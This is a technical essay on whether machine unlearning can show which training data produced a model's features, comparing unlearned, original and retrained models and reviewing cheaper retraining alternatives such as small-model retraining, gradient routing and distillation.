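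Retraining removed some of the original model's features and produced new ones, to a similar extent. On images from the deleted classes, none of the eight unlearning methods closely reproduced the retrained models' features. Influence unlearning left the original features almost unchanged. Other methods, including some that scored well on the usual tests, changed the features a great deal but did not bring them close to those of the retrained models.

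The results on flower photographs, which none of the models had trained on, are the most worrying for claims about where features come from. On these images, the original models lacked little of what the retrained models had, with a discrepancy of 0.049. All eight unlearning methods did worse, with discrepancies from 0.050 to 0.160, the highest being for training on random labels. A new final layer trained on features from models unlearned this way classified 75.5% of the flowers correctly, compared with 89.7% for the original models and 90.3% for the retrained ones. A team with only the original and unlearned models would see a loss of 14 points and might conclude that the deleted classes had taught the model to recognise flowers, but the retrained models did as well as the originals without those classes.

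Dolgova and colleagues also checked whether the mismatched features caused such differences. In models unlearned with SalUn, a method that changes only selected weights, adding the missing features back recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and on photographs of pets, but adding random features didn't. Removing extraneous features as well brought the models' relearning closer to that of the retrained ones. Some of that improvement occurred even when they combined the removal with random additions, so the specific features account for only part of it.

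They give a mathematical example of why unlearning may fail to produce a feature that retraining would. Every input contains a simple signal that predicts the label, and two numbers whose product also carries information about the label. In the retain set, the product agrees with the label. In the forget set, it has the opposite sign and is larger, so the two effects cancel exactly over the full data. The original network learns only the simple signal. If training omits the forget set, however small, the product becomes informative and the network relies mainly on it.

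Unlearning would therefore have to build a feature that the original model never had. If the forget set is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, training on random labels for the forget set, with or without further training on the retain set, leads to a ratio of $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$ of the simple signal's strength to that of the component that captures the product. This ratio is 9.5 for a forget set of 5%, whereas it goes to zero under retraining. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the retrained model's ratio, but sometimes takes almost as long as retraining. Although the exact cancellation is artificial, the experiments on CIFAR-100 also found new features after retraining.

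The comparison is limited to features that are directions of high variance in one layer, with no known function. A feature counts as present if any one of the 20 models has a good match for it, even if the other 19 don't. Once a feature has a match, differences in its strength don't affect $D$, so $D$ can't support claims about strength.

No study seems to have compared a named feature, attention head or circuit across original, unlearned and retrained models. Some work on unlearning uses circuits for another purpose. *CURE* (2026), for instance, locates the circuits that a language model uses to recommend products, then uses them to decide which parts of the model to change. The comparison would be a fairly small experiment for induction heads, because Chen and colleagues have already retrained Pythia models without chosen samples. Someone could unlearn the same samples from the original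 models and compute the induction score of every head in all three versions.

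## What an unlearning result can show about where a feature came from

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers have to argue from the original and unlearned models alone. Suppose a team unlearns the LaTeX and XML from a Pythia model, and the induction score of its strongest head falls from 0.456 to 0.150. They might argue as follows:

1. The induction heads weakened when the team unlearned the LaTeX and XML.
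2. As far as induction heads are concerned, the unlearned model resembles a model retrained without that text.
3. So the induction heads came from the LaTeX and XML.

The team has measured the weakening but only assumed the resemblance. Let $s$ be the score of the feature in each model. Then

$$\underbrace{s_{\text{orig}}-s_{\text{unl}}}_{\text{measured change}}=\underbrace{s_{\text{orig}}-s_{\text{retr}}}_{\text{effect of the data}}+\underbrace{s_{\text{retr}}-s_{\text{unl}}}_{\text{error of unlearning}}$$

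The team has measured the change after unlearning, but wants to know the effect of the data. In the earlier invented comparison of five seeds, the models retrained without LaTeX and XML scored 0.420 on average. The measured drop of 0.306 therefore combines a data effect of 0.036 with an error of 0.270 from the unlearning procedure, which is almost nine tenths of the drop.

The unlearned model only has to resemble the retrained model in the feature being studied. It could write bad prose and still have the same induction heads as the retrained model. Similar outputs don't guarantee that the feature matches, since Lee and colleagues found that models with nearly the same outputs relearned at very different speeds. Even a perfect match to the final retrained model wouldn't test claims about timing during training.

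The assumption also affects which unlearning method to choose. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the term "machine unlearning", points out that if the forget set contributed to an ability, a model equivalent to the retrained one must lose that ability too, however useful it is. A method designed to keep the ability may be good for editing a model, but it isn't unlearning in this sense. Developers usually prefer the method that best preserves general performance. In a study of where a feature came from, this preference could lead researchers to choose the method that best hides the data's contribution.

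### The four possible outcomes

If the feature is simply present or absent in each model, there are four cases.

| | Retrained models lack the feature | Retrained models have the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model lacks it | The feature needed the data | Collateral damage: the feature would have formed anyway |
| Unlearned model has it | Unlearning left the feature in place and at most suppressed its effects | The feature didn't need the data, because other data can produce it |

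A team without retrained models knows whether a feature survived unlearning, but not whether it would have formed in a model retrained without the data. The team can also reach the right conclusion by luck. This happens if the procedure destroys every induction head and the heads needed the data to form, or if it changes nothing and they didn't need the data.

People can easily underestimate how often models retrained without the relevant data still have the feature. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows pictures of SpongeBob made by an image generator that was trained on openly licensed images, without any of him. If the training data really contained no trace of him, the generator must have combined other things it learned. Someone who made an ordinary generator unlearn SpongeBob, and found that it could no longer draw him, would probably have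 concluded that the ability came from pictures of him.

The right column also depends on which data the claim is about. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates two goals that researchers often confuse. "Untraining" removes the influence of particular examples, and "unlearning" removes the influence of every training example of the same kind. Each goal has its own retrained model. Removing 2,000 LaTeX documents from a corpus with a million of them would hardly change the retrained model, whereas removing all million might change it a lot. So the same unlearned model, lacking induction heads, could be a very poor stand-in for retraining without the 2,000 documents but a good one for retraining without any LaTeX.

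Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition of unlearning to behaviours that come from an identifiable set of training examples. They suggest that edge detection in image models may have no such set, because a model can learn it from so many different examples. The same may be true of induction heads, since nearly every document repeats some of its words. There may then be no good answer to which data produced the induction heads, although one can still ask what would happen if the model were trained without LaTeX.

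The flower photographs in the study by Dolgova and colleagues, described in the previous section, are an example of collateral damage that looks like evidence of origin. Suppression, the opposite error, is also common, and both can occur in the same experiment. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) continued pretraining nine small language models on text that contained invented facts, some to forget and some to keep. For the retrained models, they used the same text without the facts to forget. Five seeds per model gave 45 comparisons.

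Gradient ascent and NPO often raised the loss on the forgotten facts far above the retrained model's. But these two methods, and a third that also trains on the text to be forgotten, mostly suppressed only the wordings they had trained on. Between 77% and 87% of the models they produced failed a test for leftover knowledge that used new wordings. Methods that edit the weights more directly, such as the task vector method, made the model forget the facts in other wordings too, but damaged facts it should have kept. So whether a fact seems to be gone can depend on the method, its settings and the phrasing of the question.

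Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one on the sentences used for unlearning may not reveal what the unlearned model retains. Yang and Yeung selected the unlearned models that came close to the retrained one on those sentences and tested them on new wordings of the same facts. The models' loss was on average 2.82 lower than expected for facts they had never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher.

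### Two readings of the physics result

After Zhao and colleagues unlearned mathematical Wikipedia with GRACE, perplexity on physics articles rose from 5.48 to 10.64, an increase in loss per token of $\ln(10.64/5.48)\approx0.66$. That increase is the sum of the change retraining would have caused and the error of unlearning, and the experiment does not separate the two.

Llama-2 may have learned part of its physics, such as how to follow a derivation, from mathematical articles. If so, a model retrained without them would also predict physics badly. Alternatively, physics articles and textbooks would have taught it all of this anyway. In that case, the retrained model's perplexity would be close to 5.5, and the rise came from gradient ascent damaging weights used for both subjects.

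Performance fell most in subjects close to mathematics, which Zhao and colleagues find encouraging, but both readings predict that pattern. Dolgova and Stich found that the error of unlearning grows with similarity to the forget set, so subjects near mathematics would be affected most even if they didn't depend on it. Running GRACE again wouldn't help, since it would presumably produce the same numbers. A useful comparison would have to include a model trained without the mathematical articles, which nobody has produced. Damage from the unlearning seems the likelier explanation for most of the rise, because the training data probably included plenty of mathematics outside Wikipedia.

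Yang and Yeung prove a general version of this point. Suppose two situations are identical in everything a team can measure without retraining, but their retrained models differ. Any rule for interpreting the measurements gives the same answer in both, so it must be wrong in at least one. Under further assumptions, they show that a team can reliably pick a good unlearned model without retraining only if the measurements determine the retrained model's loss on the forgotten facts.

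A model that never trained on a meaningless invented fact should do as badly on it as on any other unseen fact, so loss on unseen facts shows how a retrained model would do. This doesn't hold for facts that a model can partly guess. TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, comes with a model retrained without some of the authors. Its loss on the missing answers was only about 0.5 to 2, because it had learned from the other authors' data what such answers look like, while the loss on new, unseen questions was about 8. A team that used the loss on new questions as its target would have rejected even an unlearned model that matched the retrained one exactly. Physics is surely more like TOFU than like meaningless facts, since so much of it can be inferred from other text.

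### What each control rules out

Controls can't replace the retrained model, but they can show that some explanations of a lost feature are wrong.

The simplest check is to unlearn a random sample of the training data of the same size. If the induction score falls as far as it did with LaTeX, the procedure damages the heads whatever the text. The results of Zhao and colleagues show why this check is needed. They unlearned problems about different algorithms and tested the models on XSum, a news summarisation task. Unlearning any one of eight topics, from backtracking to dynamic programming, lowered the score from 18.2 to between 14.7 and 15.1. News summaries are unlikely to depend on each of these topics, and to almost the same degree. A much more plausible cause is a common effect of the procedure or of the format the problems share.

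A fair control needs to match more than the size of the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a small random part of a forget set can work about as well as the whole set, so the number of documents is a poor guide to how strongly the procedure changes the model. The team should also match the number of steps and report how far the loss rose on each set. For the same reason, a larger drop after unlearning one corpus doesn't show that the corpus contributed more.

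Unlearning random text doesn't control for the repetitiveness of LaTeX. Gradient ascent on repetitive text penalises the model for predicting repetitions, which could weaken induction heads regardless of which data produced them. To test for this, the team can unlearn similar text that the model never trained on, such as LaTeX papers written after its training data ends. If this lowers the induction score just as much, the original drop isn't evidence that the heads came from LaTeX, because text that contributed nothing to them has the same effect.

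Unlearning the new papers may well also remove what the model learned from the old ones. But it would equally remove a skill the model had learned from source code, and the score would drop by the same amount. The procedure's effect depends on what the text is like, so the team can't use the drop to determine where the skill came from.

Some evidence suggests that such controls will often give results similar to those from the real forget set. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) used language models to write textbook-style forget sets about biosecurity and Harry Potter. Text written by Mistral, one of the models being unlearned, worked as well as or better than text from GPT-4o-mini, although Llama 3 did worse with its own biosecurity text. An appendix to *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes a more direct test, which compared how hard it was to unlearn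 sentences from the training data and other sentences. With gradient ascent on a one-billion-parameter model, resistance to unlearning barely helped identify which sentences came from the training data once the researchers had accounted for each sentence's starting loss. It scored 0.54 on one collection of sentences and 0.40 on another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

That experiment used single sentences, and a whole corpus might behave differently. Still, it suggests that the seen and unseen LaTeX should have similar starting losses. Otherwise, a larger effect from the seen text might only reflect how well the model already predicted it.

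The team can also use control features, meaning features that should not depend on the forget set. Yang and Yeung did this with facts. For each fact, they subtracted the base model's loss from the unlearned model's loss, where the base model had not yet trained on any of the invented facts. They compared these differences between the forgotten facts and similar facts that the model had never learned. If the differences were lower for the forgotten facts, some knowledge of them remained. On wordings held out for this test, it rejected the original model in all 45 comparisons and accepted the retrained model in 44.

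A test like this needs enough controls. With four forgotten facts and four control facts, there are $\binom{8}{4}=70$ ways to divide the eight ranks between the groups, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/70\approx0.014$. Yang and Yeung tested up to 20 unlearned models at a time and needed a p-value below $0.05/20=0.0025$, which no result could have reached with four controls. With 16 control facts, the minimum fell to $1/4845\approx0.0002$, and the test rejected 498 of 820 models. Adding controls took only forward passes, with no further training. A study of induction heads could likewise check whether many other heads weakened.

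Using several unlearning methods and stopping points guards against a result that depends on one choice. Methods that fail in different ways are the most useful, so gradient ascent and the task vector method make a better pair than gradient ascent and NPO. Agreement between methods is still weak evidence if they share an error, as all eight did on the flower photographs. Sometimes no stopping point works. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) reports cases where gradient ascent couldn't unlearn text without ruining the model, and attributes these failures to the method's effect on similar data.

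Retraining at a small scale is the only one of these controls that measures the error of unlearning directly. The team unlearns LaTeX from a small model, retrains the same model without it and compares the two. They then have to assume that the larger model would behave similarly. Some evidence on induction heads supports this assumption. Chen and colleagues found that synthetic text modelled on the samples that most influenced their 14-million-parameter model raised the induction score of the 160-million-parameter model by 9.8%. Text modelled on the larger model's own influential samples raised it by only 2.6%. The same kind of data therefore seems to help at both sizes. But the error of unlearning might not carry over between sizes, and no one has tested whether either does at the scale of Llama-2.

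Researchers should also run the small retrained models through every test they use on the unlearned models. Yang and Yeung first required unlearned models to meet fixed limits on damage, but found that the retrained model met all the requirements in only one of 45 comparisons. When they repeated the retraining, the loss on individual facts commonly shifted by up to 0.8 to 2.9, depending on the model family. An unlearned model can't reasonably be expected to match a retrained model more closely than retrained models match each other.

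### How far a result should change the odds

With enough small retrained models, a team can estimate how often unlearning gives the right answer. In an invented example, a team collects 20 claims that a feature needs a particular corpus to form, and retraining shows that 10 are true and 10 are false. Unlearning removes the feature in 9 of the 10 true cases, but also in 6 of the 10 false ones.

They now test a new claim on a large model, having given it a 30% chance of being true. Of 100 such claims, 30 would be true and 70 false. The feature would disappear in 27 of the true cases and 42 of the false ones, so the probability that the claim is true, given that the feature disappeared, is

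$$\frac{0.30\times0.9}{0.30\times0.9+0.70\times0.6}=\frac{27}{69}\approx0.39$$

The experiment raises the probability only from 0.30 to 0.39. If the feature had disappeared in just 1 of the 10 false cases, the same calculation would give $27/34\approx0.79$. The difference comes entirely from false alarms, because the procedure detects true origins equally well in both versions. Studies that report only features lost after unlearning the expected corpus don't measure how often false alarms occur.

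A feature that survives can be more informative. In the version with six false alarms, it would survive in 3 of the true cases and 28 of the false ones, so survival lowers the probability from 0.30 to about 0.10.

Twenty claims are too few for precise estimates. If 1 of 10 false claims gives a positive result, the 95% confidence interval for the true false-positive rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. At 45%, the probability that a claim is true after a positive result would be 0.46 instead of 0.79. Repeating the experiment with a new seed also adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same method will tend to make the same mistake. No one seems to have measured these rates for claims about the origins of features.

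### What unlearning is good for

Unlearning can still save a lot of retraining by narrowing down which corpora to test. Suppose a feature needs 4 of 48 corpora. With the invented rates above, and false alarms on one in ten of the corpora the feature doesn't need, unlearning would pick out about 8 corpora, including most of the 4. The team could then retrain without each of those instead of each of the 48. If the false alarm rate were six in ten, they would still have about 30 to test. Screening by unlearning can also miss redundant sources.

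Researchers can also use unlearning to rank corpora by their influence on a model. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* suggests that methods such as UnTrac could help reveal the sources of abilities such as step-by-step reasoning. Researchers could use a ranking to choose which corpora to test as sources, but it couldn't show that a model trained without those corpora would lack the ability.

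The largest effect in a ranking should also be compared with what chance would produce. Zhao and colleagues name breadth-first search as important for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Unlearning it lowered the score from 39.2 to 37.6, the largest drop for any of the 17 algorithm topics. But the 17 scores average 38.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If they differed only by chance, the lowest would typically be about 1.8 standard deviations below the average, which is roughly where the breadth-first search score is.

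Zhao and colleagues also compare the patterns of damage left by unlearning different corpora. The patterns for economics, quantitative finance and statistics papers have correlations above 0.95, which Zhao and colleagues suggest means that such corpora can largely replace one another in training. Correlations would also be high if the unlearning procedure had the same side effect whichever corpus was removed, or if the model needed the corpora together.

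Some questions don't need a retrained model. A developer may want to know whether unlearning mathematics from Llama-2 would harm its physics, and the GRACE result shows that it would if the developer used GRACE. On either reading of the result, the procedure changed weights that the finished model uses for physics. This shows what the model relies on now, which can differ from what it originally learned from. One model might learn to copy from LaTeX and later use the same heads mostly for names in novels, while another might learn to copy from novels and later use the heads for LaTeX. Unlearning LaTeX could damage the heads in both models, which would correctly show that both use them for LaTeX.

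### What a study should report

A reader can judge a claim about a feature's origin if the study reports:

- whether the claim concerns the feature's existence, strength or timing, and whether it is about the forget set itself, a whole corpus or all text of that kind;
- the evidence that the forget set was in the training data, and an estimate of how much similar text remains outside it;
- the unlearning objective, optimiser, learning rate and stopping rule, and whether the team fixed them before measuring the feature;
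- the feature's score in the original model and throughout unlearning, with the variation between seeds and the scores of other heads that might have taken over its function;
- the same scores after unlearning several random samples and similar unseen text, with the starting loss and the rise in loss for each;
- what happened to the feature in a relearning test;
- the size and number of any retrained models, and every case in which unlearning and retraining disagreed;
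- how many corpora and features the team tested, including those that showed no effect;
- a conclusion no stronger than the comparison allows. Without retrained models, that is "unlearning LaTeX weakened the induction heads", and "the induction heads came from LaTeX" remains a hypothesis.

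## Cheaper ways to train without the data

A team that can't afford to retrain a large model can still test such a hypothesis by retraining a smaller model, retraining for less time, or starting from saved weights. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can also design the training so that some data's influence is easier to remove later.

### Retraining smaller models

If training text grows in proportion to parameter count, compute grows with the square of model size. A model a hundredth of the size then takes a ten-thousandth of the compute, so a team can run several seeds, include random controls, and delete each suspected source separately. The team can then test claims about existence, strength, timing and substitution, but only for small models.

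The effect of removing training data can change with model size. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared models trained with and without chosen domains of text. They used the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that the full-data model needed to reach the other model's loss. A small model that never trained on children's stories about deadlines had a ratio of 0.65 on such stories. It predicted them as well as the full-data model had after 65% of its training, so other stories had taught it much of what it needed. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between those trained with and without the data widened on the removed domains but stayed small on other text.

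Training a small model without a corpus can understate how much that corpus matters to a large one. The problem may be smaller for induction heads, which form even in Pythia's 14-million-parameter model, than for specialised knowledge that a small model barely learns from any data.

Imperfect filtering could cause the opposite error, in which the small retrained model lacks a feature that the large one would have. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite data-poisoning research which found that the number of malicious samples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of LaTeX, the documents that a filter misses might be too few for a small model to learn a feature but enough for a large one, whose bigger corpus contains more of them.

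Retraining models of several sizes gives some protection against both errors. An effect that stays the same over a hundredfold range of sizes is more likely to hold at the next size up than an effect measured at only one size.

### Retraining only while the feature forms

Studying a feature that forms early doesn't require a full training run. Chen and colleagues retrained their Pythia models only through the period when the heads emerge, starting either from scratch or from a published checkpoint. A run that stops at step 2,000 of 143,000 uses 1.4% of the compute of a full run.

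A shorter training run could make it practical to retrain much larger models. Each Pythia step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, 2,000 steps would take about $1.7\times10^{20}$ operations, or 390 hours of A100 time at 40% of peak speed. That is about half of what Chen and colleagues used for all their small models. They did not retrain the larger models they studied, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, because full retraining takes too much compute, and only examined which samples had the most influence. A shorter run might have been enough if the heads form early in those models too, which a team can check from saved checkpoints.

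Window retraining is best suited to timing claims. Testing an existence claim requires keeping the LaTeX out for longer, in case the heads form late. Returning to the ordinary data after the window would bring back the high-influence samples, since Chen and colleagues found them spread evenly through the training data.

The window also shouldn't end too soon. When Chen and colleagues duplicated influential samples, the induction scores of the 70- and 160-million-parameter models dropped at first. They interpret this drop as a sign that the heads were emerging faster. A team that stopped during the drop would have concluded that the samples harmed the heads.

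The method is less useful for features that develop gradually, such as factual knowledge. It also requires the training data in its original order and, for a run that resumes from a checkpoint, the optimiser state. Few developers publish all of this.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

If a dataset was used only in fine-tuning, the team can go back to the last checkpoint before that data was introduced and repeat the later training without it. This produces a true retrained model, and the compute required depends only on how much training followed the checkpoint.

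Model State Arithmetic, a method from Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, avoids repeating that training. It starts from a checkpoint with weights $\theta_0$, saved before the model trained on the forget set. Fine-tuning the checkpoint on the forget set gives weights $\theta_1$, and fine-tuning it on an equally large sample of the retain set gives $\theta_2$. The unlearned model is then

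$$\theta_{\text{unl}}=\theta_{\text{orig}}-\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)+\beta(\theta_2-\theta_0)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of each change. The compute grows with the size of the forget set, not with the whole training set. The task vector method makes a similar subtraction but fine-tunes the finished model. Rezaei and colleagues argue that this gives a worse estimate of the data's effect, because the finished model has already learned the forget set.

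They fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on TOFU's 200 fictitious authors and then unlearned 20 of them. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was closest to the correct one, to the answer of a model retrained without the 20 authors, or to a deliberately wrong one. For the other authors, an answer counted as a success if it was closest to either the correct answer or the retrained model's answer.

| Model | Avoids the correct answer | Matches the retrained model's answer | Succeeds on other authors |
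|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Retrained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Model State Arithmetic, checkpoint just before TOFU | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Model State Arithmetic, checkpoint 3.5 trillion tokens earlier | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Task vector | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 |

Model State Arithmetic came closest to the retrained model's answers, with a score of 0.42, but it's hard to tell how close that is to the best possible score. The retrained model presumably scored 0.99 because the test compared its answers with themselves. A second retrained model would make up different details about authors who weren't in its training data, and might score much lower. Rezaei and colleagues would need to test such a model to find the best possible score.

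Model State Arithmetic had its clearest success on RESTOR, a benchmark in which training on false documents damages a model's knowledge of real people and things. Llama-3.1-8B answered 64.8% of the questions correctly without the false documents and 44.3% after training on them. Model State Arithmetic raised the score to 64.0%, while no other method got above 49.2%. This result is encouraging because most unlearning methods don't produce knowledge or features that the original model lacks.

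Model State Arithmetic can also overshoot the result of retraining. On one test of whether a set of books had been in the training data, the original model scored 1.00 and the retrained model 0.45. The method scored 0.37 with the nearest checkpoint but 0.04 with one from about halfway through pretraining. Rezaei and colleagues count any score below the retrained model's as full success, but for an origin claim such a score is an error.

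In all these experiments, the model first saw the forget set after the main pretraining. But LaTeX is scattered throughout Pythia's data, so the only checkpoint from before the model saw any is the random initial network. The results also cover only outputs, not relearning or internal features. So the method is better suited to screening datasets that a developer added late than to proving where a feature came from.

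### Training a model for later removal

SISA, which trains separate networks on separate parts of the data, can be more useful for studying features than for deleting scattered text. If a team puts all the LaTeX in one part, every other network has been trained without it. Comparing these networks with others trained on equal amounts of mixed text would test an existence claim directly.

SISA also divides each part into slices and saves the weights before adding each slice. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) explains that a deletion then requires retraining only from the save made just before the affected slice. If the LaTeX comes last, the save just before it is a model trained without LaTeX, though on data in an unusual order.

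The drawback is that each network trains on only a fraction of the data. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) calls the result an ensemble of weak learners. A feature may be missing from all of them just because each trained on too little text. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that on complex tasks, SISA has to be combined with methods such as transfer learning. But starting from a pretrained network would reintroduce the LaTeX if that network had trained on it.

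Gradient routing uses a single network and controls which weights each document can change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) adds extra neurons to a network, directs most of the learning from the forget set into them, and deletes them after training. The researchers tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with stories that mention trees or forests as the forget set. When they had labelled all of these stories, filtering them out before training gave the model that was hardest to retrain on the topic. Gradient routing did better than filtering when some labels were missing.

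Cloud and colleagues explain this by absorption. Once the extra neurons contain useful features, the network also uses them on unlabelled stories about forests, so training puts less pressure on the other neurons to learn the same features. Absorption helps remove hazardous knowledge, but it could badly mislead a study of where a capability came from. Suppose training on LaTeX forms induction heads in the dedicated part of a network. The network would then use those heads on ordinary prose and might never form others. Deleting them would remove copying altogether, even if a model trained only on prose would have developed its own heads.

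Shilov and colleagues partly address this in their version, Selective Gradient Masking. They switch off the dedicated weights for some of the retained text, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology articles as the forget set, and switched off the dedicated weights for 10% of the other articles, leaving them on for the rest.

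After the dedicated weights were deleted, the model took 350 steps of fine-tuning to match the biology loss of an ordinary model. A model trained without the biology articles took 325 steps, and a model unlearned with RMU took 50. The anamnesis index is therefore about 1.08 for the dedicated-weights method and 0.15 for RMU. The dedicated-weights method used about 5% more compute than ordinary training. But before fine-tuning, its model had a higher biology loss than the model trained without biology articles, and even than one also trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science. One possible reason is that deleting the dedicated weights also removed biology learned from the other articles, which a retrained model would have kept.

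Roland and colleagues developed another version, GRAM, which adds a small module for each domain. In the experiment on children's stories, one training run approximated five separately filtered models. With the relevant module removed, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.61 on stories about deadlines, close to the filtered model's 0.65.

GRAM would be a poor choice for induction heads, however, because its modules are feed-forward layers and contain no attention heads. Batches from a removable domain also update the shared weights, with a probability of 0.3 in the stories experiment and 0.5 in a larger one. If LaTeX were such a domain, its batches would train attention heads that stay in the model after the module is removed. Setting this probability to zero and never using the LaTeX module on other text would prevent both this and absorption. The shared part would then be an ordinary model trained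 without LaTeX.

These methods can't answer questions about a model already trained in the usual way. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports an attempt to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a pretrained model. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on questions about hazardous biology after those parts were removed. Masking stops new text from changing the other weights but doesn't remove the knowledge they already hold. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) instead freezes pretrained models of up to 32 billion parameters and trains small added modules. This can isolate what a model learns in fine-tuning but not what it learned earlier.

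### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee and colleagues found that even a model trained to match a retrained model's outputs quickly relearns what was removed if its training started from the original weights. Their remedy, Unlearn-and-Distill, applies ordinary unlearning and then trains a randomly initialised network to reproduce the unlearned model's next-token probabilities on unlabelled pretraining text.

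The new networks sometimes relearned Korean or arithmetic almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Results were worse when the teacher was poor. In arithmetic, the teacher made with RMU got only 62% of the retained problems right, compared with 80% for a teacher made with a method that makes predictions on the forget set uniform. The network distilled from the RMU teacher was also less resistant to relearning.

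Training a whole new network takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ denotes the unlearned weights and $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network. $\alpha$ controls how much the unlearned weights shrink, and $\beta$ scales the noise. Setting $\alpha=0$ changes nothing, while $\alpha=\beta=1$ gives a fresh network. They then distil the unlearned model into the damaged copy until the copy recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or completes one pass through the pretraining data, whichever comes first.

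Damaging the model more slowed relearning but also made the repair take longer. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 was enough for a noticeable improvement on Korean, whereas arithmetic needed at least 0.55. Lee and colleagues report that, at the strongest settings, a model treated with UNDO was as resistant to relearning as one trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

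The saving in compute may be smaller than that, because they measure it in training steps and each distillation step also runs the teacher. If the backward pass takes twice the compute of the forward pass, a teacher of the same size adds about a third to each step. Then 60–80% of the steps would take about 80–107% of the compute, unless the team had stored the teacher's outputs in advance.

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model, to remove hazardous knowledge. It slowed relearning but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88% on average. They suspect they distilled for too short a time, on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by one of the researchers, argues that thorough unlearning may never take much less compute than retraining, because a network's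 weights support many abilities at once and removing one means rebuilding much of what the others use. The account also cautions that damaging the weights is necessary for robust removal but doesn't guarantee it.

For a study of features, the more serious problem is that a distilled network learns from its teacher's outputs instead of the text, so it picks up the teacher's errors. If unlearning LaTeX has suppressed copying only in LaTeX documents, the teacher still copies in prose, and its probabilities train the new network to copy. Induction heads will then probably form, even if LaTeX was the only text that could have produced them. If unlearning has damaged copying everywhere, the new network imitates a teacher that doesn't copy and may never form the heads, even if training on the text itself would have produced them.

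The pretraining text also includes the forget set. If the teacher gives uniform predictions on LaTeX, the new network has to learn to recognise LaTeX to match them. A model retrained without LaTeX would get no training signal to develop that feature.

UNDO adds another complication because its student keeps some of the original weights. In one comparison, Lee and colleagues used $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, so the student started from $0.4\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+0.06N$. If the weights and the noise are of similar size and unrelated, the student's starting weights are much smaller than the unlearned model's but point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. An induction head in the finished student could therefore be the old head restored.

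A distilled network is a fair stand-in for a retrained model only if the teacher's outputs match the retrained model's on all the text used for distillation. Even then, there is evidence only that the two relearn at similar speeds, not that they have the same features. Distillation is also not a reliable way to find out when a feature would have formed during training on text. A team that has the retain set would do better to train on it directly. Distillation makes more sense when the original training data is unavailable, as with Llama-2, but the result should then count as weak evidence.

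*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) works without a teacher. It resets about 30% of a network's weights and retrains only those weights on the retain set. The other 70% are still influenced by the forget set, so this isn't equivalent to full retraining either.

### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on the claim as well as the budget.

| Claim | Much less compute than one full run | Enough compute for several full runs |
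|---|---|---|
| The feature needs the data to exist | Retrain small models of several sizes | Retrain the full-size model with several seeds |
| The data makes the feature stronger | Retrain small models with many seeds | Retrain the full-size model with many seeds |
| The data makes the feature form earlier | Retrain the full-size model only while the feature forms | Do the same with more seeds and random controls |
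| Other data can replace the source | Retrain small models without each source, then without both | Do the same at full size |
| The feature came from a late fine-tuning set | Repeat the fine-tuning without it, or screen with Model State Arithmetic if too much training followed | Repeat all the training after the last checkpoint before it |

A team with enough compute for only one full training run should usually use it to retrain a model without the data rather than to run UNDO. One retrained model can be enough to refute an existence claim, but confirming the claim usually requires retraining with more seeds.

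A team with no budget for retraining can use unlearning with controls to choose which corpora to test later. A developer planning a new model could also leave the corpus under study until the end of training and save a checkpoint just before adding it.
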